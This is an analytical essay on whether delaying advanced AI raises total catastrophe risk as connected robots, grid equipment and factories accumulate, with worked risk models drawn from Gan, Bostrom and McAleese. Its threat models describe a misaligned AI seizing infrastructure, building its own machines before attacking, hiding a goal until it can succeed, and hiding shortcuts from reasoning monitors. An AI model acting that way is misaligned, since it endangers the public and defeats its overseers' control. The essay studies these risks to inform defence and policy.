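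The transition periods affect how much a delay can achieve. A one-year pause that began in January 2027 would end within weeks of the start of the act's main requirements. A five-year delay from the same date would include four years of sales under them. If a class of machine grew by 20 per cent a year, at least 52 per cent of the stock would then be covered:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.2^4 = 52 per cent.

At 8 per cent growth the figure is 26 per cent, plus any machines owners replaced. Fast growth therefore makes good rules take effect sooner, but the old machines remain just as attackable until somebody repairs or retires them.

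In 2024 Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU because the car's older electronics did not meet the vehicle regulation's requirements. The Macans it had already sold are still on the road. The regulation, which the United States does not apply, makes manufacturers manage cyber risk for a vehicle's whole life. This matters a good deal for cars that get their software from a central server.

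The North American grid standards are stricter about patching than most. An operator has 35 days after checking for security updates to install them or adopt a plan to reduce the risk another way. The second option is sensible for a substation that cannot easily go offline, but it lets an operator comply for years without fixing the flaw. A newer standard, which takes effect in stages in 2028 and 2030, requires operators to watch for intruders inside their networks as well as at the edge.

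None of these grid standards covers a company that can switch off 500,000 home inverters from its own servers. Lithuania has gone further than most countries by barring Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations. But the ban applies only above 100 kilowatts, about twenty times the size of the home inverters in the earlier example.

### Separate networks and manual controls

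The NCSC bases its confidence in good security practice on attacks that used familiar weaknesses. But some defences also work against flaws nobody has found yet.

Network separation is the main defence of this kind. An operator can put controllers on a network with no route to the office or the internet. If managers want live readings from the plant, a device called a data diode can send them out but physically cannot carry anything in. An attacker may know of fifty flaws in the controllers and have no way to use them. Separation therefore lowers *s* in the identity all at once, without anyone having to find and repair particular flaws.

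Separation fails when people bring in outside devices. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, could spread on USB sticks to reach computers with no internet connection. Contractors also plug in laptops, and staff add modems to avoid long drives at night. Separation costs money every year, since staff must travel to make adjustments they could otherwise make from home. Separation also gives no protection from an AI that the owner has put in charge of the plant.

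Manual controls can help even then, if they do not pass through the computers that the AI runs. They can shorten the outage, as in Ukraine, though they do not keep an intruder out. When criminals encrypted files on computers at Norsk Hydro, an aluminium company, in March 2019, staff kept some plants running by hand with printed instructions, and some retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and would have cost more without people who remembered the old methods.

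The number of trained workers limits how much equipment a company can run by hand. Suppose a water utility has 40 pumping stations and one worker can run four by hand. It needs ten workers at a time, or 30 a day in three shifts. A utility that normally runs all 40 stations from one control room with two people on duty does not have 30 trained workers, and during a regional attack its neighbours would have none to lend.

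This defence can weaken during a delay. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (*Load-Bearing*, 2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour in American infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. Existing AI can replace control-room staff even during a pause on new models, so a company would need to keep enough staff and have them practise regularly just to maintain its current manual skills.

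### Resilience and who pays for it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the social effects of AI, consider the main protection against catastrophe to be resilience, the ability to withstand harm, limit it and recover. They set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and developed it with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which calls resilience the most neglected defence and says it must become central. The three writers expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making one company's model safe would not remove the danger from everyone else's.

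Infrastructure defences can protect against several threats at once. A waterworks that can run by hand is better protected against a criminal, a misaligned AI and a faulty software update, and its managers don't need to know which will come first. Preparing for manual operation is also useful if advanced AI takes decades to arrive, whereas alignment research doesn't help a town whose pumps fail after a faulty update.

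Narayanan and Kapoor are much less favourable to delay. They argue that drastic measures to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though very important, technology, partly because restricting AI to a few companies makes society depend on them, so a single failure can do more harm. The same danger arises when one server controls a million machines. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and they object mainly to people who treat preserving present arrangements as the goal.

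Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker against the most capable AI. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and they expect people to stay in control. Someone who thinks an AI could out-plan every government will not expect hand-operated valves to stop it, but still has reason to want them. Limited attacks could come first, and a weaker misaligned AI might fail if machinery were hard to seize.

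Delaying advanced AI does not by itself make infrastructure more secure. American water systems have had decades to secure their controls. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. Over another five years without such a requirement, water systems would probably connect more pumps without making many more of them secure.

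One reply to this objection applies to defences that already have money and a deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act will make new products safer by 2030 whether or not advanced AI has arrived, and Google's programmers will go on replacing unsafe code. A delay lets more of that work finish before advanced AI arrives. It helps much less where the work has no approved budget, as at many small utilities.

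Hardening infrastructure need not be enormously expensive. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each needed $100,000 for separate networks, spare controllers and training, the total would be $5 billion, plus yearly upkeep. Pendleton and colleagues point to hundreds of billions of dollars in expected private investment in AI, and argue that the boom is strong enough to support resilience measures if governments and companies act before changes become too expensive. If a pause shrinks the boom, it may also shrink the easiest source of money for hardening, so supporters of delay would do well to secure the funding before the pause begins.

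## What delay gains for alignment research

Delay might also lower the risk on arrival, because it gives alignment researchers more time. The fifth premise is that this gain is too small to outweigh the added danger from machinery. Estimates of the gain differ enormously, and neither of the two given here is a measurement. McAleese guesses that a year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, while in the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* a year's pause lowers it by 35 points.

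### How a pause lowers risk in Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models the 18 months AI takes, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe in the model is takeover.

Danger comes from two sources, which match the earlier distinction between state risk and step risk. State hazard comes from operating a model: the longer a misaligned model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

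danger per month = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed at which capability rises, and *S* is safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger. A pause sets *v* to zero, which removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the existing model stays in use and *h* remains.

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the danger over all the months. At full speed *H* is 1.386, which gives a 75 per cent chance. Three-quarters of *H* comes from the last three months, when models are strongest and improving fastest.

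Now suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, while computing power stands still. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, so a year of it leaves 36 per cent. The later danger falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Keeping the existing model in use for another year adds only 0.018, because that model is not yet very dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is then

1 − e^(−0.511) = 40 per cent.

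Gan chose the 8.3 per cent so that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, so citing that result as a discovery would be a mistake. The 75 and 40 per cent come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Its 40 per cent was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause.

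### When safety research is less productive

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that current models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts that as a reason for optimism but points out that a regulator can't base a rule on it.

The formula for the 12-month pause shows how much the result depends on this number. The table also uses different values for the risk at full speed, since many people put it well below 75 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though the questions were somewhat different.

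| Productivity of safety research | Risk after the pause, if 75% at full speed | If 25% at full speed | If 10% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's figure | 17.1% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Gan's figure | 40.0% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| Half | 57.2% | 16.2% | 6.2% |
| A quarter | 66.6% | 20.3% | 8.0% |
| Zero | 75.7% | 25.4% | 10.2% |

If the research is useless, this pause slightly increases the risk, because the existing model runs for an extra year. The starting risk matters almost as much as how productive the research is. If someone puts the risk at 10 per cent, any delay can lower it by at most 10 percentage points, so a fairly small added danger from infrastructure could cancel the gain.

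Slowing development late can do more harm than this early pause. Gan also tests a rule that slows development whenever the monthly danger would exceed a cap. If research is half as productive as assumed, the rule delays development by up to 25 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 82 per cent. If research is a quarter as productive, the delay reaches 52 months and the chance of catastrophe 95 per cent. The chance rises because dangerous models stay in use for years while researchers slowly learn how to make the next one safe.

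That result assumes the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent however weak the research is. If weaker research raises that risk, halving research productivity takes it to 94 per cent, and the cap lowers it to 88 per cent. People who disagree about whether a slowdown helps may therefore disagree about how risky full speed would be.

### What researchers do with the time

The gain also depends on how the developer uses the computing power that a pause frees. Gan compares two pauses that each use a year's lead over rivals, assuming that computing power grows as usual. The chance of catastrophe falls by 55 percentage points, to 20 per cent, if the developer moves the freed computing power into safety research, but by only 12 points, to 63 per cent, if all of it goes to customers. The developer still learns something from watching its models in use, but at half the normal rate.

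The second pause is the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, which it intends as a stopgap. It is also the pause most likely to speed the spread of existing AI into machinery, so in Gan's model it looks like the worst of the pauses for infrastructure risk.

A developer could go further and spend a year using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power would quadruple during that year, so it could then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 2 per cent, or to 8 per cent if research were about 30 per cent less productive. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies would accept unless forced to.

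Regulators would also have to check that "safety research" really is safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be very hard, because much research advances both safety and capability. It suggests making companies publish the results, so that any advance in capability helps their rivals too. In a version of Gan's model where a fifth of the computing used for safety research also advances capability, the pause still lowers risk, but by 49 points instead of 55.

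### Pausing early or late

Bostrom thinks researchers can reduce risk fastest once a system capable enough to matter exists. Before then, they must work on weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can test the real system and use its own abilities to help them. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and divides it into stages:

- very rapid progress for weeks or months
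- fast progress for about a year
- slower progress for several years, at roughly the rate before the system existed
- very slow progress after that.

Suppose the risk is 40 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year before the system exists, but by 50 per cent in the year after. An extra year beforehand would lower the risk to 38 per cent, and an extra year afterwards would lower it to 20 per cent. These rates are invented, and Bostrom's are assumptions too. His model works out what follows if there is a windfall, meaning a faster fall in risk once the system exists, but it isn't evidence that there will be one.

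In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time to pause is the very beginning. The value of one more month of waiting is roughly

danger removed from the future − danger added by waiting.

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It falls as development proceeds and becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous and little development is left to protect.

Gan also tests Bostrom's idea directly, assuming that safety research triples in productivity as models improve and that early knowledge loses half its value by the end. In this test, the developer pauses for a year, puts its research computing into safety, and then follows the original schedule.

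| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

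Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, pausing at once does only about three points worse. It matters more whether lessons from weak models still hold for strong ones, because the result is about 15 points worse if half of them don't.

The two models conflict less than they appear to because they start at different times. Gan's month zero is when AI has already automated software engineering, which the median forecasts of AI Futures Project members place between 2027 and 2030. Bostrom's late pause begins once a full system exists, roughly when Gan's main scenario ends and no further danger is counted. Neither result shows that a pause today would be worth as much as one at those later times. The AI Futures Project is confident that AI development should slow sharply once AI automates software engineering,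 but its members disagree about whether it should do so now.

A late pause is also hard to carry out. The AI Futures Project warns that people who plan to pause later may not do it, because the government changes its mind or because nobody agrees that AI has reached the threshold until it has passed more dangerous ones. Bostrom says that competition leaves a leading company only a few months for precautions. He also worries that people might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

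If a late pause does work, the infrastructure argument is much weaker. The pause lasts months or a few years, so little extra machinery goes online before advanced AI is in general use.

### Counting the people alive now

Bostrom's preference for short delays has another source, separate from the windfall. He counts years of life for people alive now and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one, which would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the risk starts at *p* and declines at a continuous rate *r*, the best wait in years is

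(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after. If the result is negative, it is best to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these waits:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining risk | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
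| 90% | 1.7 years |

Rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless for people who are ageing in the meantime.

McAleese guesses that a year of research would cut a 50 per cent risk by one percentage point. In Bostrom's model, that is too slow to justify any wait. One person in 40 dies during the year, and an immediate launch would have had a 50 per cent chance of giving them a much longer life, so waiting loses 1.25 points and gains one. McAleese counts only existential catastrophe, so on the same figure delay is worthwhile. The two conclusions are consistent because they answer different questions, and only McAleese's question is about total risk as defined here. Bostrom's windfall could still be real, because it depends on how fast researchers learn and not on whose lives count.

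Bostrom also considers letting the launch date depend on safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time, and developers test again after each further round of safety work. The tests can identify a terrible system fairly quickly, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones works better than fixing the date in advance, provided the developer really will wait.

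### Other risks that grow during a delay

A safe superintelligence might protect people from other existential dangers, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer, even without any attack on infrastructure. Using figures from philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, McAleese estimates that dangers that build up steadily, including nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. That is about 1/300 of the one percentage point that McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove.

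New technologies other than AI are a bigger concern. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-caused dangers. Together they come to about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so delay would still reduce risk by much more than these dangers add.

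The danger may not be spread evenly over time, though. If superintelligence arrives before people can engineer an extinction-level pandemic, it might prevent one. If a five-year delay reverses that order, people face the whole 3.3 points of risk without its help. On McAleese's figures, alignment research would still lower risk by five points in that time, but a one-year delay that reversed the order would add more risk than it removed. McAleese would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies as well.

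One point a year is a rough guess. McAleese expects easy problems to run out, but also expects more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as AI approaches its final form. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so progress is steady. At that rate, solving alignment would take about 50 years. In Gan's scenario, one year removes 35 points, partly because AI is doing much of the research by then. The value of a year of delay could easily differ that much between 2022 and 2029, but nobody knows whether it does.

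Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They point out that standing still is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner and make people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier version (2024), they also note that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

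Suppose a level of technology carries a 0.5 per cent risk for every year that people stay there, and moving to the next level carries a one-off risk of 3 per cent. The total risk is about 8 per cent if people stay ten years and about 5.5 per cent if they stay five. Moving faster reduces the risk that builds up over time but doesn't change the risk of the move itself. Gan uses the same accounting to show that if safety research achieves nothing, a permanent limit on the share of computing power used for capability research always raises risk in the model, by 5.4 percentage points in one example.

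But the 2024 paper considers speeding up all technology equally, including vaccines and other protection. A pause on stronger AI that lets safety research and hardening continue is different because it slows only the dangerous work, which could reduce both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger against a halt that also stopped safety research or made countries too poor to pay for protection.

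### Telling whether time makes AI safer

Without a measurement of productivity, people may look to companies' safety tests for signs that extra time helps, but the results are easy to misread. For example, a company might shelve a model that fails its alignment tests and, a few weeks later, release another that passes.

That would show the company can act on a bad result. It would be only weak evidence that the extra time made the difference, because the second model is a different model that the company may have trained differently from the start. If the company delayed only the release and continued its research, the case would also resemble Bostrom's testing policy more than a halt to development.

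A model that passes a test may still be unsafe. An agent that cheats on 1 per cent of a million tasks cheats 10,000 times. Cheating is also easier to test for than a hidden goal that a model would act on only when it expected to succeed.

Some apparent progress in safety may only hide the problem. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning couldn't tell which. The AI Futures Project counts avoiding this kind of training among the safer but more expensive ways to build AI.

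If researchers cannot tell real improvement from concealment, extra time may produce less safety than test scores suggest. But extra time could also help them develop better tests. Evidence that it does would be more useful than a low cheating rate, because it would help measure the research productivity that Gan's results depend on.

### The missing infrastructure

In Gan's formula, *h* and *k* depend only on the AI's capability, and *S* depends only on safety research. Under this formula, an AI of a given capability is therefore equally dangerous in 2027 and 2037, unless safety research has advanced in between. The formula has no term for the robots, vehicles and automated factories that people install during a delay.

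To include them, *h* and *k* would have to change with the date as well as with capability. They would rise if new machinery made takeover easier and fall if hardening reduced exposure faster than new machinery added to it. The other models have the same gap. In Bostrom's formulas, the risk from AI can fall as safety research advances, but nothing makes it rise during a delay. McAleese allows for war and a hardware overhang but puts no numbers on either.

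The gap matters little for a 12-month pause, because little machinery goes online in that time. Over a ten-year halt, the stock of robots could more than double, and alignment researchers might solve most of the problems they can solve without stronger models.

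## When delay raises total risk: a worked calculation

During a delay, alignment research makes advanced AI less likely to be misaligned, but new machinery may make a misaligned AI more likely to succeed. A small model can combine these two effects with the risk during the delay itself. Its inputs are invented, so its results are illustrations, not forecasts, but it shows which inputs matter most.

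### The condition

The letters here have new meanings. Let *p* be the chance that advanced AI is misaligned when it arrives, and *q* the chance that a misaligned AI succeeds in causing a catastrophe. The risk on arrival is

*A* = *p* × *q*.

Research lowers *p* at a rate *s* a year. Machinery raises the odds of success, *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), at a rate *k* a year. This *k* is the rate at which exposure would grow without new protection, minus the rate at which hardening lowers it. It is negative if hardening is faster. Both rates compound continuously, so after *t* years

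*p* has become *p* × e^(−*st*), and the odds have become odds × e^(*kt*).

Working with odds keeps *q* below 100 per cent however much machinery there is. It also means that *q* grows more slowly than its odds. The logarithm of the odds is ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*), and differentiating it gives

*k* = (growth rate of *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*), so growth rate of *q* = (1 − *q*) × *k*.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so *A* grows at (1 − *q*)*k* − *s*. Delay therefore raises the risk on arrival at first only if

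(1 − *q*) × *k* > *s*.

If *q* is 20 per cent and research removes misalignment at 10 per cent a year, delay raises total risk only if *k* exceeds 12.5 per cent a year. That threshold rises to 200 per cent a year if *q* is 95 per cent.

Waiting also carries its own risk, *w* a year. Over the whole delay,

total risk = 1 − e^(−*wt*) × (1 − *A*).

### A five-year delay

The calculation starts with *p* = 0.30, *q* = 0.20, *s* = 0.10 and *w* = 0.001. Without a delay, the total risk is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6.0 per cent, which is within the range of the researcher surveys that Gan cites. After five years, *p* falls to 0.30 × e^(−0.5) = 0.182. If *k* is 0.15, the odds of success rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^(0.75) = 0.529, so *q* rises to 0.529 ÷ 1.529 = 0.346. The risk on arrival is then 0.182 × 0.346 = 6.3 per cent, and the five years of waiting add about half a percentage point.

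| | *k* = 0.15 | *k* = 0.10 | *k* = 0.15, but *q* starts at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk without delay | 6.0% | 6.0% | 28.5% |
| Chance of misalignment after five years | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Odds of success, before and after | 0.25, 0.529 | 0.25, 0.412 | 19, 40.2 |
| Chance of success after five years | 34.6% | 29.2% | 97.6% |
| Risk on arrival | 6.3% | 5.3% | 17.8% |
| Risk while waiting | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
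| Total risk with delay | 6.8% | 5.8% | 18.2% |

In the last column, as in the first, the machinery more than doubles the AI's odds of success. But its probability of success rises by less than three percentage points, because it would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. The alignment research helps as much as before, so delay cuts the risk by more than a third. The starting risk in that column is close to the 25 per cent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022, as cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

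In the first column, growth in exposure raises risk by 0.3 points more than alignment research lowers it. The other 0.5 points of the net increase come from *w*, the waiting risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Ord's estimates imply roughly that rate for engineered pandemics and other new technologies, so most of the net increase need not involve connected machinery.

The length of the delay also matters, because total risk first rises and then falls. As *q* rises, (1 − *q*)*k* shrinks, so machinery adds less each year while research keeps removing the same proportion of *p*. With *k* at 0.15, the risk on arrival peaks after 4.6 years, when *q* reaches one-third. The total risk peaks at about 6.9 per cent after roughly seven years and drops below 6.0 per cent again after about 16. Someone who accepts these inputs should prefer no delay, or a very long one, to a delay of seven years. But the case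 for a very long delay rests on the strong assumption that alignment research keeps its pace for 16 years.

### How much waiting risk a delay can bear

Delay lowers the total for as long as

[*s* − (1 − *q*)*k*] × *A* ÷ (1 − *A*) > *w*.

If exposure does not grow (*k* = 0), this reduces to a rule that Bostrom reports from earlier work, which is to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. With the starting inputs, waiting is then worthwhile unless it carries a risk above 0.64 per cent a year. With *k* = 0.10, the limit drops to 0.13 per cent. Growth in exposure can therefore cut the limit by four-fifths without raising the risk on arrival.

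It also shortens the best delay. With *k* = 0 and *w* = 0.001, waiting keeps lowering total risk for about 18 years, until the risk on arrival has fallen to about 1 per cent.

### The speed of alignment research

Estimates of *s* differ far more than estimates of how fast machinery is spreading. McAleese's guess that a 50 per cent risk falls by one percentage point a year makes *s* about 0.02, while the 8.3 per cent a month in Gan's scenario makes it about 1.03. If *q* is 20 per cent, delay raises the risk on arrival when *k* exceeds 2.5 per cent a year using McAleese's figure, or 129 per cent a year using Gan's.

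The stock of industrial robots grows by 7 to 9 per cent a year. If an AI's odds of success grew at that pace and nobody did any hardening, the argument against delay would succeed on McAleese's figure and fail on Gan's by a factor of more than ten. Better counts of robots would not settle which figure is right. Part of the gap between the two figures may be real, because research becomes more productive as AI improves. If so, the infrastructure argument is strongest against a delay that lasts for years and starts early, while alignment research is slow.

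### Changing the assumptions

Alignment research might stall. Suppose *k* is 0.10 and research stops making progress after two years. Total risk after a five-year delay is then 7.6 per cent instead of 5.8. Ending the delay after two years would have given 5.9 per cent, so a long delay is safer if somebody can tell that research has stalled and is willing to end the delay early. Otherwise the last three years add machinery and waiting risk without any alignment progress to offset them.

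Harm might grow faster than exposure. Turchin and Denkenberger expect later attacks to do more damage but give no rate. If the odds of a successful attack rise with the square of exposure, and exposure grows by 10 per cent a year, then *k* is 0.20 and total risk after five years is 7.8 per cent. The squared relationship also makes protection more valuable. If hardening shrinks exposure by 5 per cent a year, total risk falls to 3.4 per cent when the odds rise in proportion to exposure, and to 2.9 per cent when they rise with its square.

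The risk could also jump. If AI became self-sufficient during the delay and this doubled its odds again, the 6.8 per cent in the first column would become 9.8 per cent. How much weight this case deserves depends on whether Cotra's or Lee's view in Asterisk is closer to the truth.

Machinery might also spread more slowly without better AI. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production grows by 23 per cent a year on average, doubling about every three years. If an AI's odds grew that fast, a five-year delay would end at 8.5 per cent. If halting AI progress halved the growth, it would end at 6.1 per cent, almost the same as with no delay. Even the halved rate may be too high, since the number of robots in use takes years to catch up with a rise in production.

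The last variation, which changes the result most, is that an AI that arrives early may build its own machines before it attacks. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought reached a similar figure by other methods. But Epoch AI finds that output cannot grow much faster than it does now until new factories open, and that the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current rate.

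Suppose an AI waits three years before attacking. Its odds of success stay the same in the first year and double in each of the next two.

| | AI arrives now | AI arrives after a five-year delay (*k* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment | 30% | 18.2% |
| Odds of success on arrival | 0.25 | 0.529 |
| Odds of success three years later | 1.0 | 2.12 |
| Chance of success three years later | 50% | 67.9% |
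| Total risk, including the risk while waiting for the AI to arrive | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The delay now lowers the risk, although *k* has not changed. The machines people install during the delay matter less to an AI that can build its own, but the five years of alignment research help as much as before. This holds only if people leave the AI in place for those three years, as they might if it was behaving well.

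### Haste, hardening and limits on connection

If machinery makes delay dangerous, one can respond by developing AI sooner, by protecting the machines, or by connecting fewer of them and giving AI control of fewer. We can compare these responses using the case where *k* is 0.15, assuming that 0.05 comes from machines an AI would have to break into and 0.10 from machines whose owners put AI in charge of them.

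| Response | *k* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay alone | 0.15 | 6.8% |
| No delay | – | 6.0% |
| Delay, with enough hardening to offset the growth in machines an AI could break into | 0.10 | 5.8% |
| Delay, with no further handing over of machines | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Delay, with both measures | 0 | 4.1% |

Delay alone carries more risk than no delay. Adding either protective measure makes delay safer than no delay, and adding both cuts the risk by almost a third. The split between 5 and 10 points is a guess, and it determines which measure reduces risk more. Hardening would matter more if owners kept AI out of their control rooms.

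Hurrying AI beyond its normal schedule reduces total risk only slightly in this case. If AI arrived two years early, the total risk counted from today would fall from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent. *p* would be 37 per cent instead of 30, because researchers would have two fewer years. If the rush also made them careless and raised *p* to 40 per cent, the benefit would disappear.

Lowering *k* reduces risk whatever the other inputs are, but moving faster reduces it only when growing exposure and waiting risk together outweigh alignment progress. If the AI already has a 95 per cent chance of success, however, the two protective measures together lower the 18.2 per cent risk by only half a percentage point. For people who expect an AI that strong, alignment research is a far better use of money.

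Operators can limit connections without unplugging everything. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with partners in six other countries, recommends that operators start with a formal business case for each connection, recording whether anyone needs it, what harm an intruder could do through it, whether it would make the plant harder to isolate in an emergency, and which senior person owns the risk. The guidance also recommends opening connections only when staff need them. A connection that a contractor uses for two hours a week would then be open about 1 per cent of the time, although an intruder already inside the contractor's network could wait for those two hours. Operators should also have a tested procedure for running the plant by hand if a connection fails.

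The NCSC presents these principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, so an operator can ignore them. They also cover connections but not delegation, which would need a similar record of each permission an AI receives.

McAleese prefers slowing other dangerous technologies for a similar reason. Slowing them while speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, would preserve the time for alignment research, whereas rushing superintelligence to counter the dangerous ones would reduce it. McAleese lists autonomous weapons among the risky technologies, so this reasoning applies directly to part of the machinery discussed here.

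The argument from growth economics for speeding up technology can fail when some technologies speed up and others don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument in which the danger at time *t* is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of (1 + *t*)^(−2). This factor falls over time, making technology safer, at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the danger over all future time adds up to 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5 instead, the danger adds up without limit and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up AI while plants keep their controllers for 25 years looks more like this counterexample than like a case where all technologies speed up together.

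### If nobody hardens or limits anything

The case for haste is stronger if the protective measures won't be taken. Governments might manage to delay AI but fail to put those measures in place, because AI chips are easier to control than machines with millions of owners.

Suppose alignment research is slow (*s* = 0.03), exposure grows quickly (*k* = 0.20) and waiting is twice as dangerous as before (*w* = 0.002). A five-year delay then raises total risk from 6.0 to 11.3 per cent. Halving *k* would still leave it at 8.5 per cent, and delay would break even only if hardening stopped exposure from growing. If AI arrived two years early instead, total risk counted from today would fall from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent. The rush could raise *p* from 32 to 44 per cent before this benefit disappeared, a larger margin than in the earlier case.

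None of these inputs is absurd, and *s* is above McAleese's figure. But the conclusion depends on all of them holding at once, and on an AI of middling strength attacking soon after it arrives. It also assumes that the danger ends if the first advanced AI is aligned. If other developers could still build a misaligned one afterwards, building advanced AI sooner would bring forward a series of risks, and each new AI would have the same unprotected machinery to attack.

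Companies hurrying to build advanced AI would also be competing with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In the model, three racing companies go at full speed, as in Gan's other scenario, which takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, the time rises to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 per cent.

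That model leaves out machinery, but a rough adjustment is easy. If *k* is 0.15, the extra 51 months multiply an AI's odds by about 1.9. Multiplying all the danger on the slower path by 1.9 gives a 7.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, a tenth of the racing figure. The result depends on Gan's assumption that safety research is highly productive, so it would not persuade someone who puts *s* at 0.03.

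A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Voluntary agreements may not slow development either. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan points out that it provides for safety audits and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Hardening is easier to do alone, because a water company that separates its networks protects its own customers even if no other company does the same.

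The companies' hurry is also not evidence that haste is wise. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them. A developer who argues for speed because robots are accumulating may be right, but would have a commercial reason to argue this even if it were wrong.

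People who think alignment research is very slow have another option, which is never to build advanced AI. In Bostrom's model, this is the best choice when the starting risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves. A permanent ban still carries risk, because *w* continues for as long as the ban lasts. If *w* is 0.1 per cent a year, a ban would accumulate as much risk in 62 years as an immediate launch with a 6 per cent risk. It would take more than 300 years to match a launch with a 28.5 per cent risk.
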